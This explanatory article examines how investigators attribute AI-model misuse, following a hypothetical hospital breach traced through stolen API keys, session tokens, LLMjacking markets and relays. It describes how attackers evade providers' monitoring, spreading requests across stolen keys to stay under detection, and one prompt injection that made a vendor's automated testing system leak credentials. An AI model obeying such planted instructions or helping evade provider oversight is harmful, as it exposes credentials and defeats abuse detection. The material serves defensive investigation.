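# Stolen accounts, resellers and front companies: who is really using an AI model?

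## What a customer record shows, and the steps from an account to a culprit

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run large AI models on servers and sell access to them. Customers reach a model through a website or app, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The company builds up a customer record containing the account's identity and payment details, the network addresses that connect to it, logs of its requests and sometimes the text of those requests. When someone uses a model to break into a network or run a fraud, investigators can use that record to help find out who did it. They are seeking an attribution, a reasoned finding about who carried out an activity and for whom, stated with a degree of confidence.

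The record, however, describes an account. People steal, share, rent and resell accounts, and some open them under names other than their own, so the name on file may belong to a bystander or to no real person.

In an invented case, a hospital discovers that an intruder has copied its patient files. Investigators find a script on a rented server that the intruder abandoned. The script had sent several thousand requests to an AI model, many asking for help mapping the hospital's network. It contains an API key, a secret string that lets software send requests to a model and identifies the account to bill. The AI company looks up the key and finds that it belongs to a freight-booking firm with forty employees, which has paid its bills for two years and uses the model to draft customs forms. Nobody at the firm admits to knowing anything about the hospital.

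A valid API key does not prove that the customer is the one using it. Unless the customer has set extra restrictions, the AI company's server checks only that the key is valid and then charges the account, so anyone with a copy can use it. Website logins have a similar weakness. After a user enters a password, the site gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in, and anyone who copies the token can act as that user.

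### What the record can hold

Records are fullest for individual consumers. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) lists a user's name, contact details, date of birth, login credentials, payment information and transaction history. Each visit adds the IP address (the numerical address the connection comes from), time, browser, time zone and device identifiers. OpenAI also estimates the user's rough location from the IP address, stores prompts and uploaded files, and receives information from security partners.

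Anthropic collects much the same. Its older *Privacy Policy* (2024) lists email address and phone number among the details it collects at sign-up. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' policies, quotes more recent wording that covers the user's internet provider and operating system. The version in force since July 8, 2026, also archived there, adds data from identity checks: an image of a government document, the ID number on it, a photo or video of the user and a template of the user's facial geometry. Anthropic asks for these only in certain circumstances, and its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says the July changes apply to consumer accounts, not its developer platform.

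The freight firm is a business customer, and neither company's privacy policy covers the content it processes for business customers. Contracts and technical documentation govern that content instead. In its API documentation, OpenAI separates customer content (the prompts and answers) from "system data", which includes account information, billing records and usage statistics. So even if the company no longer has the text of the requests, it will probably still know who signed up, who paid and how heavily the account used the service.

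Some of these items are stronger evidence than others. A name typed into a form may never have been checked. A payment card ties the account to a bank's customer, but that customer may be dishonest. An IP address identifies only the last machine on the way to the AI company. A user can change it with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes traffic through another computer, often in another country, so that the website sees that computer's address. Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, mentions in the acknowledgements of *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that she uses Claude, Anthropic's model, from mainland China through a VPN connection in Singapore. Judging by the address alone, Anthropic would place her in Singapore.

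### Where the record has gaps

The text of the requests is the most revealing part of a record, and companies keep it for the shortest time. By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same 30-day limit for API customers. If Anthropic's automated classifiers flag a conversation as a breach of its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A newer page, Anthropic's *API and data retention*, describes a default under which the company retains conversation content only for certain advanced models. The two pages don't fully agree, so an investigator would be wise to treat 30 days as the default maximum and not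 count on having that long. If the hospital takes seven weeks to notice the intrusion, the requests have probably been deleted, unless a classifier flagged them at the time.

Some business customers also have an agreement called zero data retention (ZDR), under which the AI company does not store prompts or answers once it has replied. Even under these agreements, Anthropic may keep a flagged session for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse.

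In 2026 the two companies moved in different directions on ZDR. Since June 9 Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had ZDR. It justifies this in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) by saying that its classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only by looking across many requests together. The rule covers Claude Fable 5.2, its current flagship, unless Anthropic expressly grants an exemption.

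OpenAI accepts the same point about patterns but has kept ZDR available for frontier models. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system in which software checks related requests together while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but sees the text only if the customer shares it. An innocent firm that wants to help can give investigators the text, but if the account holder is the suspect, the suspect controls the evidence. OpenAI can withdraw ZDR for particular customers and models when it needs to investigate severe risks, but it notifies those customers in writing first, which would warn a guilty customer.

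Customer records have a different gap when the customer buys the model through a cloud platform. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude and OpenAI's models through a service called Amazon Bedrock, and Amazon handles the data. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores content from the Claude Fable 5 series for up to 30 days and Amazon's staff may review it, but AWS does not pass it to Anthropic. Certain large customers have zero data retention (ZDR) for the Fable models until December 31, 2026. AWS retains nothing for an older model such as Claude Opus 4.8. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

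An investigator who asks Anthropic for the prompts behind a Bedrock account is therefore asking the wrong company. The product names make it easy to confuse Bedrock with "Claude Platform on AWS", which Amazon's customers can also buy and for which Anthropic handles the retained data itself.

Apps can also hide individual users from the AI company. Suppose the freight firm had built a chatbot for its own clients. All their requests would reach the AI company under the firm's key, so they would appear to come from a single customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that app makers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a hash of the end user's name or email address, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input but is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell that one person sent two requests, though it still needs the app maker to say who that person is.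 The identifiers are optional, but OpenAI warns customers who use some of its cybersecurity models without them that the whole organization may lose access after suspicious activity. With identifiers, OpenAI could suspend just one user.

Anthropic has a comparable scheme. A business that builds on Claude or resells it can register a profile for each end user or client company, with a country, a sign-up date and hashed contact details. All of these details are optional, and Anthropic's *Create User Profile* describes them as details "as the platform states them". The profile therefore contains what the business reports about its customers, which is useful if the business is careful but worth very little if it is trying to hide them.

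### Five questions between a key and a culprit

For the hospital's investigators, "who did it?" breaks into five questions. A full set of records answers only the first of them directly.

1. Which credential did the requests use? The key in the abandoned script matches the key in the AI company's log. Barring a fault in the log, that settles the matter.

2. Who holds the account? The account holder is the person or organization that the record names. Here the firm has an office, employees and two years of payments, so the inference is a strong one. It would be much weaker for an account three days old with a prepaid card and a name that nobody had checked.

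3. Who was the actual user, that is, whoever or whatever sent the requests? It might be an employee, a former contractor, a thief who copied the key, or a customer of a relay, a service that forwards other people's requests through accounts that are not theirs. Investigators can compare the suspicious requests with the firm's normal traffic. If customs forms come from the office on weekdays and the hospital requests came at night from an unfamiliar hosting company, an outsider looks more likely, but an employee with a VPN could produce the same pattern.

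4. Who was the sponsor, the state, company or group on whose behalf the actual user acted? No sign-up form asks this. The choice of target may offer a hint, and so may infrastructure that investigators have seen in other intrusions.

5. Did a human direct the activity, in the sense of choosing its goal or target? The question arises because of agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools, without a person approving each step. One instruction to an agent can produce thousands of requests. The opening instruction might show what a person asked for, if anyone kept it; a list of times and addresses will not.

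Doubt accumulates when one answer depends on another. An investigator may be 90 percent sure who sent the requests and, assuming that is right, 90 percent sure who that person worked for. The investigator is then only 81 percent sure who the sponsor is, and the report to the hospital should not sound more certain than that.

Investigators need not answer the questions in order, and they can sometimes identify a sponsor without knowing who the account holders are. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies were accused of using them for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The names on the accounts were of little use, so Anthropic attributed the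 activity using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic stated its conclusion with "high confidence" and described the right mix of evidence. But it did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot judge how close the matches were. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused.

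### Why users hide

Many people who disguise their use of a model have no criminal intent, but often live in a country where the model isn't offered. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, citing national security, and extends the ban to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI also blocks direct access to its API from several places, including China, Russia and Iran. People in these places may also lack a foreign phone number or a bank card that the AI company accepts.

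Price is another motive. Qian found relays selling access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official rate, with payment through ordinary Chinese apps. AI companies also cap how much a flat-rate subscriber may use, and other people will pay for the quota a subscriber leaves unused. Qian describes sellers who divide a single $200 subscription among several buyers by the hour. The record for such an account names one subscriber but contains requests from several strangers.

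Other users, such as intruders, fraudsters and companies copying a rival's model, hide because they fear getting caught. They can use the same services as everyone else. Qian argues that a developer who gets around a country ban and a terrorist seeking help with a weapon could plausibly rely on the same methods. In both cases the AI company sees the relay's address instead of the user's.

This overlap limits what investigators can infer from concealment. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 relays, which they call "shadow APIs", and found that 187 research papers had used them, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the authors worked at institutions in places with restricted access, such as China. Zhang and colleagues started from published code, so their count is a poor guide to how many people use relays overall, but it shows that many ordinary academics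 do. If the requests in the hospital case came through a relay, investigators will know how the user reached the model, but much less about why the user wanted to stay hidden.

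## Checking whether the key or account was stolen

The freight firm says it has never heard of the hospital. That may well be true, because anyone with a copy of its key could have sent the requests, but a guilty employee would say the same. To test the claim, investigators can look for a way the key could have leaked, then try to separate the suspicious requests from the firm's normal ones.

### How keys and logins escape

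Many customers publish their keys by accident. A developer writes a key into a program so the program can reach the model, then shares the program with the key still inside. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, describes thieves who constantly search public code, mobile apps, websites and containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run). One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has handled cases in which attackers used exposed credentials in a relay within minutes. Theft would still be a plausible explanation if the freight firm published its key for only an afternoon before deleting it.

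Other thieves take credentials from people's computers using infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys and sends them to the thief. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* describes a user in Israel who downloaded a doctored copy of a strategy game and had the session data for an OpenAI account stolen. Okta sells login software, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

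Some thieves get access tokens from the users themselves. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes a group that Google tracks as UNC6993. It ran a web page that claimed to let visitors join a group of model users and tricked them into pasting in their active access tokens.

A key can also leak from a company its owner trusted. In one set of intrusions described in Anthropic's report, the attackers got a target's AI keys from its software vendors. The owner's computers might show no sign of a break-in after such a theft, so a clean security check at the freight firm would not rule out theft.

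Intruders who take over a company's cloud account may not need an existing key, because they can create new ones or switch on AI services themselves. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) summarizes an investigation by Google and its incident-response business, Mandiant. In several of the incidents, the victim had never activated the AI services that the attackers used, so investigators who started from the customer record would have found a company that had no use for the model.

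### Why a copied session token passes the login check

A site usually checks the password, and perhaps a code from a phone, only at the start of a session. After that, the server relies on the session token sent with each request until the token expires or someone cancels it. A thief who copies the token can therefore skip the check, because the owner has already passed it.

Some sites use a signed token that contains the user's permissions and an expiry date. The server verifies the signature, which proves that the site issued the token but gives no evidence of who is presenting it.

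Investigators can easily misread a login record. Suppose an employee logs in from an office laptop at nine in the morning with the right password and code. The record is good evidence of who logged in, but much weaker evidence of who sent a request at noon, because somebody else may also have had the token issued at login by then.

A sudden change of browser or location during a session would be suspicious. But Okta describes "anti-detect" browsers that can load stolen session data and send traffic through another computer so the location looks plausible.

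A copied token may fail because it has expired or because the owner's company accepts connections only from its own network addresses. A newer technique, Device-Bound Session Credentials, ties a token to one device, though Okta says it is still in its early days because each website has to add support for it. If the freight firm had such a restriction in force, investigators should be more skeptical of a claim that an outsider replayed an employee's token.

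### The market for stolen access

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in 2024 for the use of stolen access to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense. *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026), a history from the same company, dates the practice to May 2024. Attackers at first used models that the victim had already switched on, but they soon began switching models on themselves. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate driving costs to over 100000 day* reports more than 85,000 requests to Amazon Bedrock on July 11, 2024 alone.

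In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a Virginia court, accusing them of using stolen customer keys to reach its Azure OpenAI service. It said that some members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, built tools for getting around the service's safety controls, others sold access, and the buyers made harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. Customer records could not identify the defendants, because they named the firms whose keys the group had taken. Microsoft seized a website that the group relied on, and some suspected members responded by emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

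Morin describes silver.inc, a marketplace that by early 2026 was selling stolen access to AI systems through Telegram and Discord and taking payment by PayPal or cryptocurrency. It was part of a campaign called Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which searched the internet for poorly protected AI systems, tested what each one offered and resold the access. Pillar Security, which documented the campaign, set up a decoy that looked like an exposed AI system and recorded 35,000 attack sessions in 40 days. Several groups were behind those sessions, so the figure measures interest in exposed systems, not the size of silver.inc's business. Techzine's *Google: hackers built an attack campaign in six hours using AI* puts the campaign's prices at 40 to 60 percent below retail.

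Other sellers charge even less. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that his researchers had found access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97 percent, according to *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, a Chinese-language account of the interview by 龙. At that rate, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the AI company bans the account, so a buyer may use several victims' accounts in a month, leaving only a short record of activity in each.

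A low price does not prove that the access is stolen. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) reports discounts of 70 to 90 percent, but some of the sellers it covers used free trial credits from accounts they had opened under false identities, so those accounts had no innocent owner to find.

Okta's study gives a sense of how much stolen access is circulating. Sellers of infostealer data give some of it away to attract subscribers. Okta analyzed one such giveaway, which appeared on Telegram on August 2, 2026, and contained data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 Anthropic session tokens on 404 machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

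Okta's claim that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens depends on counting Google tokens, which it found on 4,144 machines. A Google login opens email and many other services as well as Gemini. Anthropic's tokens, found on about 7 percent of the machines, are a better guide to AI use. An unexpired token may also be useless if the provider has already logged the user out. Still, this was a single free sample that anybody on the channel could download.

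The people who steal access are often not the people who use it. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has noticed a "division of labor" between criminals who break in and criminals who resell the access. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes one group, UNC6780, that collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminal groups. Even if the hospital's investigators had found whoever copied the freight firm's key, that person might have been a wholesaler who had never heard of the hospital.

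### Theft as cover

Anthropic's report says that attackers can sell stolen credentials, use them to get computing power at someone else's expense, and disguise their own activity as the owner's. The disguise is valuable to anyone who expects an investigation. An account opened under a false name may look suspicious as soon as someone examines it, whereas the freight firm's account has a two-year record of honest business.

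One attacker in the report, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause), relied entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic tracks this person as GTG-50029. In spring 2026 the hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist stole about 140,000 records, some including people's political opinions, from one political campaign platform.

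The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The hacktivist found them in public containers, checked that they worked and rotated requests among them, which mixed the hostile traffic with the owners' own. An investigator who looked up any of those keys would have found an owner who had no part in the campaign.

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. They also collected victims' AI keys during their intrusions, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In the same period they kept attacking a nonprofit, and one of them worked on an online shop for stolen payment cards whose web address imitated that of the French national police.

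An attacker who uses one key for weeks leaves more evidence in its log. If that log shows break-ins at unrelated organizations and repeated work on the same criminal shop, the key owner's business can hardly explain the activity. The shop also gives investigators a lead, because its builder has to register its address and talk to customers.

A stolen key can provide especially good cover when it belongs to an AI company. GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. The attacker planted instructions in material that an AI vendor's automated testing system processed, causing the system to leak the credentials it held, including the vendor's keys for several AI providers. The attacker then switched from their own keys to the vendor's to continue attacking the vendor, along with unrelated targets. A follow-up campaign hit about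 thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic says the attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it.

A company that tests AI systems may send unusual prompts all day, so hostile ones could stand out less there than among requests about customs forms. But the switch between keys can also help investigators. If requests under the attacker's own key stop and requests under the vendor's key continue the same task minutes later, both sets of requests probably have the same author.

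Some owners lose their credentials while trying to buy cheap access. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised discounted access to Claude. It secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Victims may be poor witnesses, because explaining the theft means admitting that they tried to buy unauthorized access, and an embarrassed employee might say nothing.

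Criminals now sell tools designed to run on other people's keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking program called MONST3R-AI. The buyer enters stolen OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets. A buyer could use the spending limit to keep the theft small enough for the key's owner to overlook. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight, the security company that found the advertisement, could not verify this.

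We can't tell from these cases how often the cover works, because Anthropic can report only the attackers it found. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it separated GTG-50029's requests from those of the keys' owners.

### Separating the thief's traffic from the owner's

Volume is the easiest thing to check, and greedy thieves far exceed an account's normal volume. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, describes a May 2026 case in which an intruder sent nearly 200,000 requests through a company's cloud account in two minutes. If the freight firm normally sends 2,000 requests a day, it would need about 100 days to send that many. Sugue describes attackers who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours. Other victims learn of the theft from their bills, like the software architect in Kirk's article who received one for $25,000.

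A thief who spreads requests across many stolen keys is much harder to notice. Suppose the hospital's intruder adds 600 requests a day to the freight firm's 2,000. Volume rises by 30 percent, and someone who watches the account might ask why. If the intruder instead divides the 600 requests equally among 30 stolen keys, all from owners about as busy as the freight firm, each owner gets 20 extra requests a day, a rise of 1 percent.

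Ordinary variation would hide a rise that small. If the firm's daily total has a standard deviation of 200, it typically falls within about 200 of the average. An extra 20 is a tenth of a standard deviation, while an extra 600 is three, which is enough to be worth investigating.

The theft becomes easier to detect over time, but only slowly. If each day varies independently, then over n days the thief adds 20n requests, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to 200√n. The extra requests reach three standard deviations when 20n equals 600√n, which takes 900 days. Adding up the traffic on all 30 keys would cut this to 30 days by the same calculation, but the AI company can't work out from the totals which 30 keys to add.

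Real traffic is also less steady than this. Hultquist points out in the Financial Times interview that a company that has just installed AI systems expects its usage to jump, which makes an intruder's usage harder to notice.

Investigators therefore need to look at the requests themselves. Twenty requests are only 1 percent of the freight firm's traffic, but if they concern breaking into websites, they stand out because the firm normally sends no such requests. For this reason, content is often the best evidence, if anyone still has it. It is less helpful when the owner is a security company whose staff write similar prompts as part of their job.

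Investigators who don't have the text can still check for other warning signs, which Shivam says include unfamiliar models, unfamiliar regions and activity outside business hours. If the firm's software always uses one inexpensive model, a series of requests to the most expensive one needs an explanation. Timing is weaker evidence, because a program the firm left running overnight would also send requests at three in the morning, and a thief in the same time zone might keep office hours.

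The software that sends a request usually identifies itself with a short text called a user agent. Unit 42 published one that it had seen on malicious calls, but it is the standard text for programs written in the Go language, and many harmless programs send it too. It would be a useful clue at a firm that uses only Python, another programming language, but almost useless at a firm that uses Go.

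Network addresses can be more distinctive. Unit 42's list has twelve addresses that sent malicious calls and four different ones that attackers used for logins when stealing credentials. This fits a pattern in which some people steal credentials and others use them, although one person with several rented servers could produce the same result. A thief can also route traffic through a computer near the owner, so a familiar location doesn't prove that a request is legitimate.

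The signs are most useful in combination. Suppose the AI company finds that the 20 unusual requests on the freight firm's key came from an unfamiliar server, and that the same server used 29 other keys that day, all belonging to unrelated businesses. The company now knows to examine the requests from all 30 keys together. It also has good reason to think the freight firm is one of many victims, since 30 unrelated businesses are unlikely to use the same server and ask about the same hospital.

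### What the owner's own logs can show

The AI company can see every request made with the key, but it can't tell which ones came from the owner's systems. The owner's records may show this. Suppose the AI company's log for one day shows 2,020 requests and the freight firm's software recorded only 2,000. AI companies commonly return an identification number with each answer, and if the firm saved those numbers, investigators can match the two logs line by line and find the 20 extra requests. If those are the ones about the hospital, and the firm's network records show no connection to the AI company at those times, somebody probably sent them from elsewhere.

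Requests from an unfamiliar server suggest that the firm's computers weren't used, but they are weaker evidence that its staff weren't involved. An employee could have copied the key and sent the requests from a laptop at home, and the logs would look the same as if a stranger had stolen it. To tell which happened, investigators would have to ask who had access to the key and look for links between those people and the server.

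Cloud accounts usually also keep an audit log, which records who created each key or changed each setting. This log is particularly helpful when the intruder created the credentials. Sugue describes an attacker who repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts (accounts for software instead of people) while watching the billing page to see how much the victim was paying. An audit log could show a series of accounts that nobody at the company recognized and the address used to create them.

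Missing logs are harder to interpret. Unit 42 warns that attackers who take over a privileged developer account can switch off logging and usage alerts. An owner who is misusing the account could do the same, so a gap in the logs is suspicious but doesn't show who is responsible. If the last entry before the gap is a login from an unknown address, theft becomes the more likely explanation.

The owner could also have edited the logs before handing them over, so evidence held by outsiders is more reliable. Examples include the cloud provider's copy of the audit log and a public code site's record of when the key first appeared. Infostealer data can help in the same way. In the sample Okta studied, each infected machine had its own folder, so investigators might be able to match a folder to an employee's laptop.

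A leak can explain only the requests that came after it, so a key leaked in August doesn't explain requests made in July. Even a leak that came before the requests shows only that a thief could have used the key, not that one did. A dishonest owner might also publish a key on purpose to create an excuse.

Requests made after the owner replaces the key also help show whether it was stolen. If the suspicious requests stop and the customs forms continue under the new key, the thief probably had a copy of the old key and no other access. If the suspicious requests move to the new key, an insider looks more likely, but malware is still possible. Anthropic describes infostealers that stay on a victim's machine and send each new login to the thief, so an innocent owner could reset everything and still appear guilty.

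Even after investigators clear the owner, more than one other person may have been using the key or account. In Shivam's case, the nearly 200,000 requests varied widely in length and went to several models in several regions. The intruder also sent small requests to check that the service was still running. CrowdStrike, the security company that reported the case, concluded that many of the requests appeared to come from customers the intruder was serving through the victim's account. If the leftover requests on the freight firm's key followed the same pattern, the one about the hospital could have come from any customer of whoever stole the key.

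## Checking whether a reseller stands between the account and the user

A relay forwards its customers' requests through accounts that it can steal, buy from merchants who opened them under false names, or buy from owners who agreed to sell. Investigators therefore need to find out whether an account's requests came through a relay before they blame anyone for them.

The hospital's intruder left behind a script containing the freight firm's own key. Relays don't normally show their customers such keys, so the intruder may have stolen this one, bought it, or run a relay. Suppose investigators search the rented server again and find a second script, which also sends questions about the hospital's network, but to an unfamiliar website. No AI company recognizes the key in this script, because the website is a relay that issued the key itself.

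### How one request travels

The intruder has opened an account with the relay and paid in advance. When the script sends a question, the relay checks the intruder's balance and picks a key from its account pool, the set of accounts or keys it spreads its traffic across. This time the key belongs to a design studio. The relay forwards the question from its own server, and the AI company finds that the key is valid, charges the studio and returns an answer. The relay passes the answer to the script and deducts the cost from the intruder's balance. When the script sends another question a minute later, the relay may use a key belonging to a different customer of the AI company.

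| Party | Whom it can identify | What it can log |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | The relay | Questions, answers, times, payments and the model name that the relay reports |
| Relay | The intruder's relay account, payment details and network address | The full text of each exchange and the pooled key that carried it |
| AI company | The design studio and the address of the relay's server | Usage and times, plus the text for as long as it keeps text |
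| Design studio | Nobody | Extra usage and a larger bill |

Only the relay can connect the intruder to the design studio's account, and it probably has the records to do so, because relay software keeps them for billing. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, reports finding one of two open-source programs, one-api or new-api, behind almost every relay. Both manage customers, prices and logs. Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of their 17 relays ran on open-source systems, mainly the same two. Many companies use this software legitimately to put their own accounts behind a single gateway and track each team's spending, so its presence on a server doesn't prove that anyone is reselling access.

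If investigators don't have the relay's records but the second script saved its questions, the AI company can search its logs for the same words at the same times. A match would reveal the pooled account and the relay's server. It would also suggest that nobody at the design studio wrote the question, although the studio might still have sold access to its account.

If the AI company has deleted the text of the requests, it has to match them by time and size, and a busy relay may send dozens of similar ones in the same minute. Relay software also retries requests automatically, so a single question could appear in two customers' records.

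Other details in the AI company's log may describe the relay's software instead of the intruder's. On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about distillation by Chinese AI companies. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies describe systems that automatically clean the metadata from requests on their way to the model, and say that relays undermine traceability by design.

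### Where the accounts come from

Lenhard divides the market into four layers. Merchants sell accounts they have registered in bulk, along with virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Pool operators combine dozens or hundreds of accounts, replace those that the AI company blocks, and offer relays a single connection to all of them. The relays compete mostly on price for the fourth layer, the buyers. Qian adds that some buyers are themselves resellers, who repackage the access for individuals on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

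Qian says that hardly anyone runs the whole chain, while Lenhard finds that many operators run both a pool and a relay. When one business runs both, its own records can link a buyer to a pooled account. When the businesses are separate, investigators need the relay's logs to identify the buyer and the pool operator's logs to identify the account.

Some of these businesses are easy to find. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an ordinary office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude. Others would be hard to contact, let alone compel to hand over logs. Zhang and colleagues identified 17 relays. Individuals who gave no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and only one had a valid corporate registration in China. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their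 results.

Lenhard found that pools include accounts for apps built on AI models, such as the coding tool Kiro, as well as accounts with AI companies. For those app accounts, the AI company's records might show the app maker, which would have to work out which of its own users was reselling.

A relay can even route traffic through a business's customer-support chatbot, if the chatbot will answer questions on any subject. If the freight firm ran such a chatbot, a stranger's question about the hospital would appear in both the firm's log and the AI company's. That match would normally be good evidence that someone at the firm had sent the question. Investigators would need the chatbot's visitor records to see that it came from outside.

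Fortune (2026) reports that one network Anthropic calls a "hydra cluster" ran tens of thousands of accounts at once and spread its requests across several cloud providers. Anthropic's logs might therefore cover only part of that network's activity, with the cloud providers holding records of the rest.

### Private pools and how to recognize a relay

Some hacking groups pool accounts for their own use. In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group reported that UNC5673, a China-linked group that has targeted governments mainly in South and Southeast Asia, had used a publicly available relay program to combine several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Google also saw UNC6201, another China-linked group, try to use a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, which reduces the damage from losing any one account to a ban.

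An account like that would have a brief subscription and an early cancellation. Many honest customers also cancel early to avoid paying for a second month, so an early cancellation is weak evidence of reselling unless dozens of similar accounts follow the same pattern.

Once investigators have found a private pool, it is more useful to them than a commercial one because, if only one group uses it, they can treat all its requests as evidence about that group. Doing the same with a commercial relay would attribute the work of hundreds of strangers to a single user who doesn't exist. A pool of employees' accounts falls between the two, since the names on the accounts could be genuine and still not show which employee sent a particular request. SecureWorld says the US advisory accuses StepFun, a Chinese AI company, of balancing its traffic among such accounts.

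Google warns that the software behind these pools could hide individual usage patterns from an AI company's safety monitoring. It recommends that AI companies study the network infrastructure of known relay services. The US advisory suggests other signs, including accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately. A legitimate customer, such as a university that opens 40 accounts for a programming course, could also show most of these signs in its first week.

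An AI company could get firmer evidence by buying access from a suspected relay and sending a harmless but distinctive sentence through it. The company could then search its logs for that sentence to see which account delivered it. Repeated purchases would reveal more of the relay's accounts, but would not identify its other customers.

### Startups that sell their credits

Some pooled accounts belong to real companies that know about the pooling. AI companies and cloud platforms give startups credits to spend on their services, and some startups don't use them all. *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (Lenhard, 2026) describes brokers who buy the unused credits and resell them. One marketplace listed credits for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers at 30 to 80 percent below face value. Individuals advertise smaller amounts on Reddit, where one post offered $10,000 of OpenAI credits.

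Lenhard contacted a broker who offered $100,000 of usage a day. The broker would not hand over keys but gave buyers an address to send requests to. Lenhard infers that the broker was choosing from a pool of keys, as an ordinary relay does.

Lenhard roughly estimates that sellers were offering tens of millions of credits in total. The figure comes from advertisements, so some of those credits may not exist. Lenhard writes for the blog of Vectoral, which has a commercial interest in the problem.

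When a startup sells its credits, it is harder to tell whether its key was stolen. Like the freight firm, the startup has a real office and perhaps a long history as a customer. It didn't send the suspicious requests and may not know who did. Resale usually breaks the AI company's terms, so the founders have a reason to claim their key was stolen. Investigators could ask whether the startup received free credits, how quickly the balance fell, and whether a broker paid it at about the same time. A startup whose key was really stolen would probably have complained when its credits disappeared.

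### Intermediaries that work in the open

Many businesses pass requests to AI models with permission. OpenRouter, for example, gives developers access to models from many companies through one service. Qian says legitimate services of this kind charge standard rates under agreements with the AI companies.

Zhang and colleagues distinguished relays from authorized services by whether each one disclosed where it sent requests and whose credentials it used. An authorized service also generally names the company behind it, publishes its terms, issues proper invoices and operates only in regions the AI companies allow. It may still hide the end user from the AI company, but investigators know which business to ask and have an address for a legal request.

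Respectable paperwork doesn't prove that a reseller gets its access legitimately. Lenhard found a site called CheapCredits that offered 40 percent off every model, said it could do so because it bought in bulk, and published a data-protection agreement naming OpenAI and Anthropic. Lenhard thinks such a discount is very unlikely for anyone except an AI company's largest customers and suspects that the site gets its supply in other ways, but has no proof. OpenAI and Anthropic could find out by checking whether they have a contract with the site.

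### Why relays are so cheap

Lenhard's article on relays gives the example of a package that cost 425 yuan and bought $3,333 of Anthropic usage at official prices. That is about 0.13 yuan per dollar of usage, which the article prints as $0.13, apparently a currency error. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, 425 yuan is about $60, so the buyer paid around two US cents per dollar of usage. This agrees with the article's ranking of 49 relays, in which the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8 percent.

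No relay could charge so little if it paid the official rates. Chinese developers explain the prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay makes money from the same customer in three ways.

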